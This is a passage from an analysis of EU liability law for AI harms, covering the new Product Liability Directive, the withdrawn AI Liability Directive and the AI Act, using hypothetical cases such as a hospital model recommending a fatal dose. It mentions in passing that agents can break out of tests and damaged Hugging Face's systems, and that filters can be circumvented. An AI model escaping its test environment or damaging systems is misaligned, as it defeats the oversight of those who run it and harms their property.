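Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss of personal data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses. Hugging Face therefore could not have used it to recover the cost of repairing its systems, even if the agents had been on the market.

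A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, but its own ignorance is not enough. AI developers may rely heavily on this defence, since nobody can predict everything a model will do. Researchers already know that people can trick models and that agents can break out of tests, but Eversheds Sutherland reads the defence as applying to the particular defect rather than the general type of weakness, which would favour developers. For a model on the developer's servers, discoveries made after the release may also count. If researchers published a way round a filter in March, the developer could hardly claim that an attack using it in June exploited an undiscoverable weakness.

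States may refuse to allow the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland refuses it for all products, while Germany refuses it only for genetically engineered ones. Victims of an unforeseeable flaw could therefore win compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for other researchers would usually qualify. Software can be commercial even if it costs nothing, for instance if users provide personal data in exchange. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its paid services would therefore have a weaker claim to the exemption. If a business builds an exempt model into its own product, victims can claim from that business but not from the model's developer.

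Victims have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. They lose their claim ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product.

The 1985 directive let states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. Germany set its cap at €85 million. That would have been about €708,000 per death for 120 deaths, but only about €16,000 per death for the 5,295 deaths that India counted after Bhopal. The new directive forbids such caps, although separate rules still apply to nuclear accidents covered by international conventions. It would also stop a member state from adopting a law like Illinois Senate Bill 3444, since immunity from these claims would exclude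 liability altogether.

Removing the cap does not ensure that a developer can pay. The directive does not require insurance, and it only permits states to set up funds for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. Germany's parliament has asked the government to examine a privately financed fund. Such a fund could work like Friedman's proposal for frontier companies if developers paid into it.

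### Deployers and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A deployer is not normally liable under the directive if it has not changed the AI system, put its own name on it or imported it. Victims can still sue the deployer under national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. France also makes the keeper of a thing strictly liable for the damage the thing causes, but it is unclear whether an AI system is a thing that someone can keep in this sense.

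In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to litigate. Suppose a hospital carelessly gives a model an old blood test, the model recommends a fatal dose, and a patient dies. The family might be unable to prove that the old test, rather than something in the model, produced the recommendation. Under the proposal, the court could have presumed that link. The family would still have had to prove that the hospital was careless and that the recommendation caused the death. Courts could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems, the category for which the AI Act sets its strictest rules.

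The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), the formal withdrawal later that year came amid concern about over-regulation that followed the United States' turn towards deregulation. Supporters of the withdrawal argued that the new product liability rules and the AI Act already covered the most serious problems, and that legislators should see how those laws worked before adding another. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that this would create legal uncertainty and favour large technology companies. Victims now face up to 27 different sets of national rules on proving fault, and fault law is often their only route to compensation when a deployer caused the harm or when the loss is purely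 financial.

For mass-casualty events, the withdrawal probably hurt victims less than its critics feared. The presumption would have helped in the hospital case, where it was unclear what happened inside the model. It would have done little for the families of the 120, because the hard part for them would be showing that the website company was careless and that the chatbot's answer made a difference to the attack.

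### The AI Act as a measure of care

The AI Act does not give victims a right to compensation, but national courts could use the duties it imposes to decide how a careful company should behave. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the developer's instructions, have competent people supervise the system, use suitable input data where they control it, and keep logs. Once those duties apply, the hospital's use of an old blood test could be good evidence of fault. In Germany, a company can be liable for breaking a law meant to protect individuals if it was at fault, but the courts have not settled which parts of the AI Act qualify.

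The Act gives much less guidance about the website chatbot, because an ordinary customer-service chatbot is not usually high-risk. The Act requires a company that supplies such a chatbot under its own name to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, but that duty does not apply to a company that is only a deployer, and it is unrelated to preventing an attack. The families would have to rely on the general duty of care, for example by showing that the company had ignored warnings about the man's messages.

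Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have more relevant duties, including testing their models, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. A developer that skipped the required tests would find it hard to claim it had taken reasonable care. If a court also regarded those duties as mandatory product safety rules, breaking them could create a presumption that the model was defective. Obeying the AI Act would help a developer much less, because the directive excuses a defect only if complying with the law caused it.
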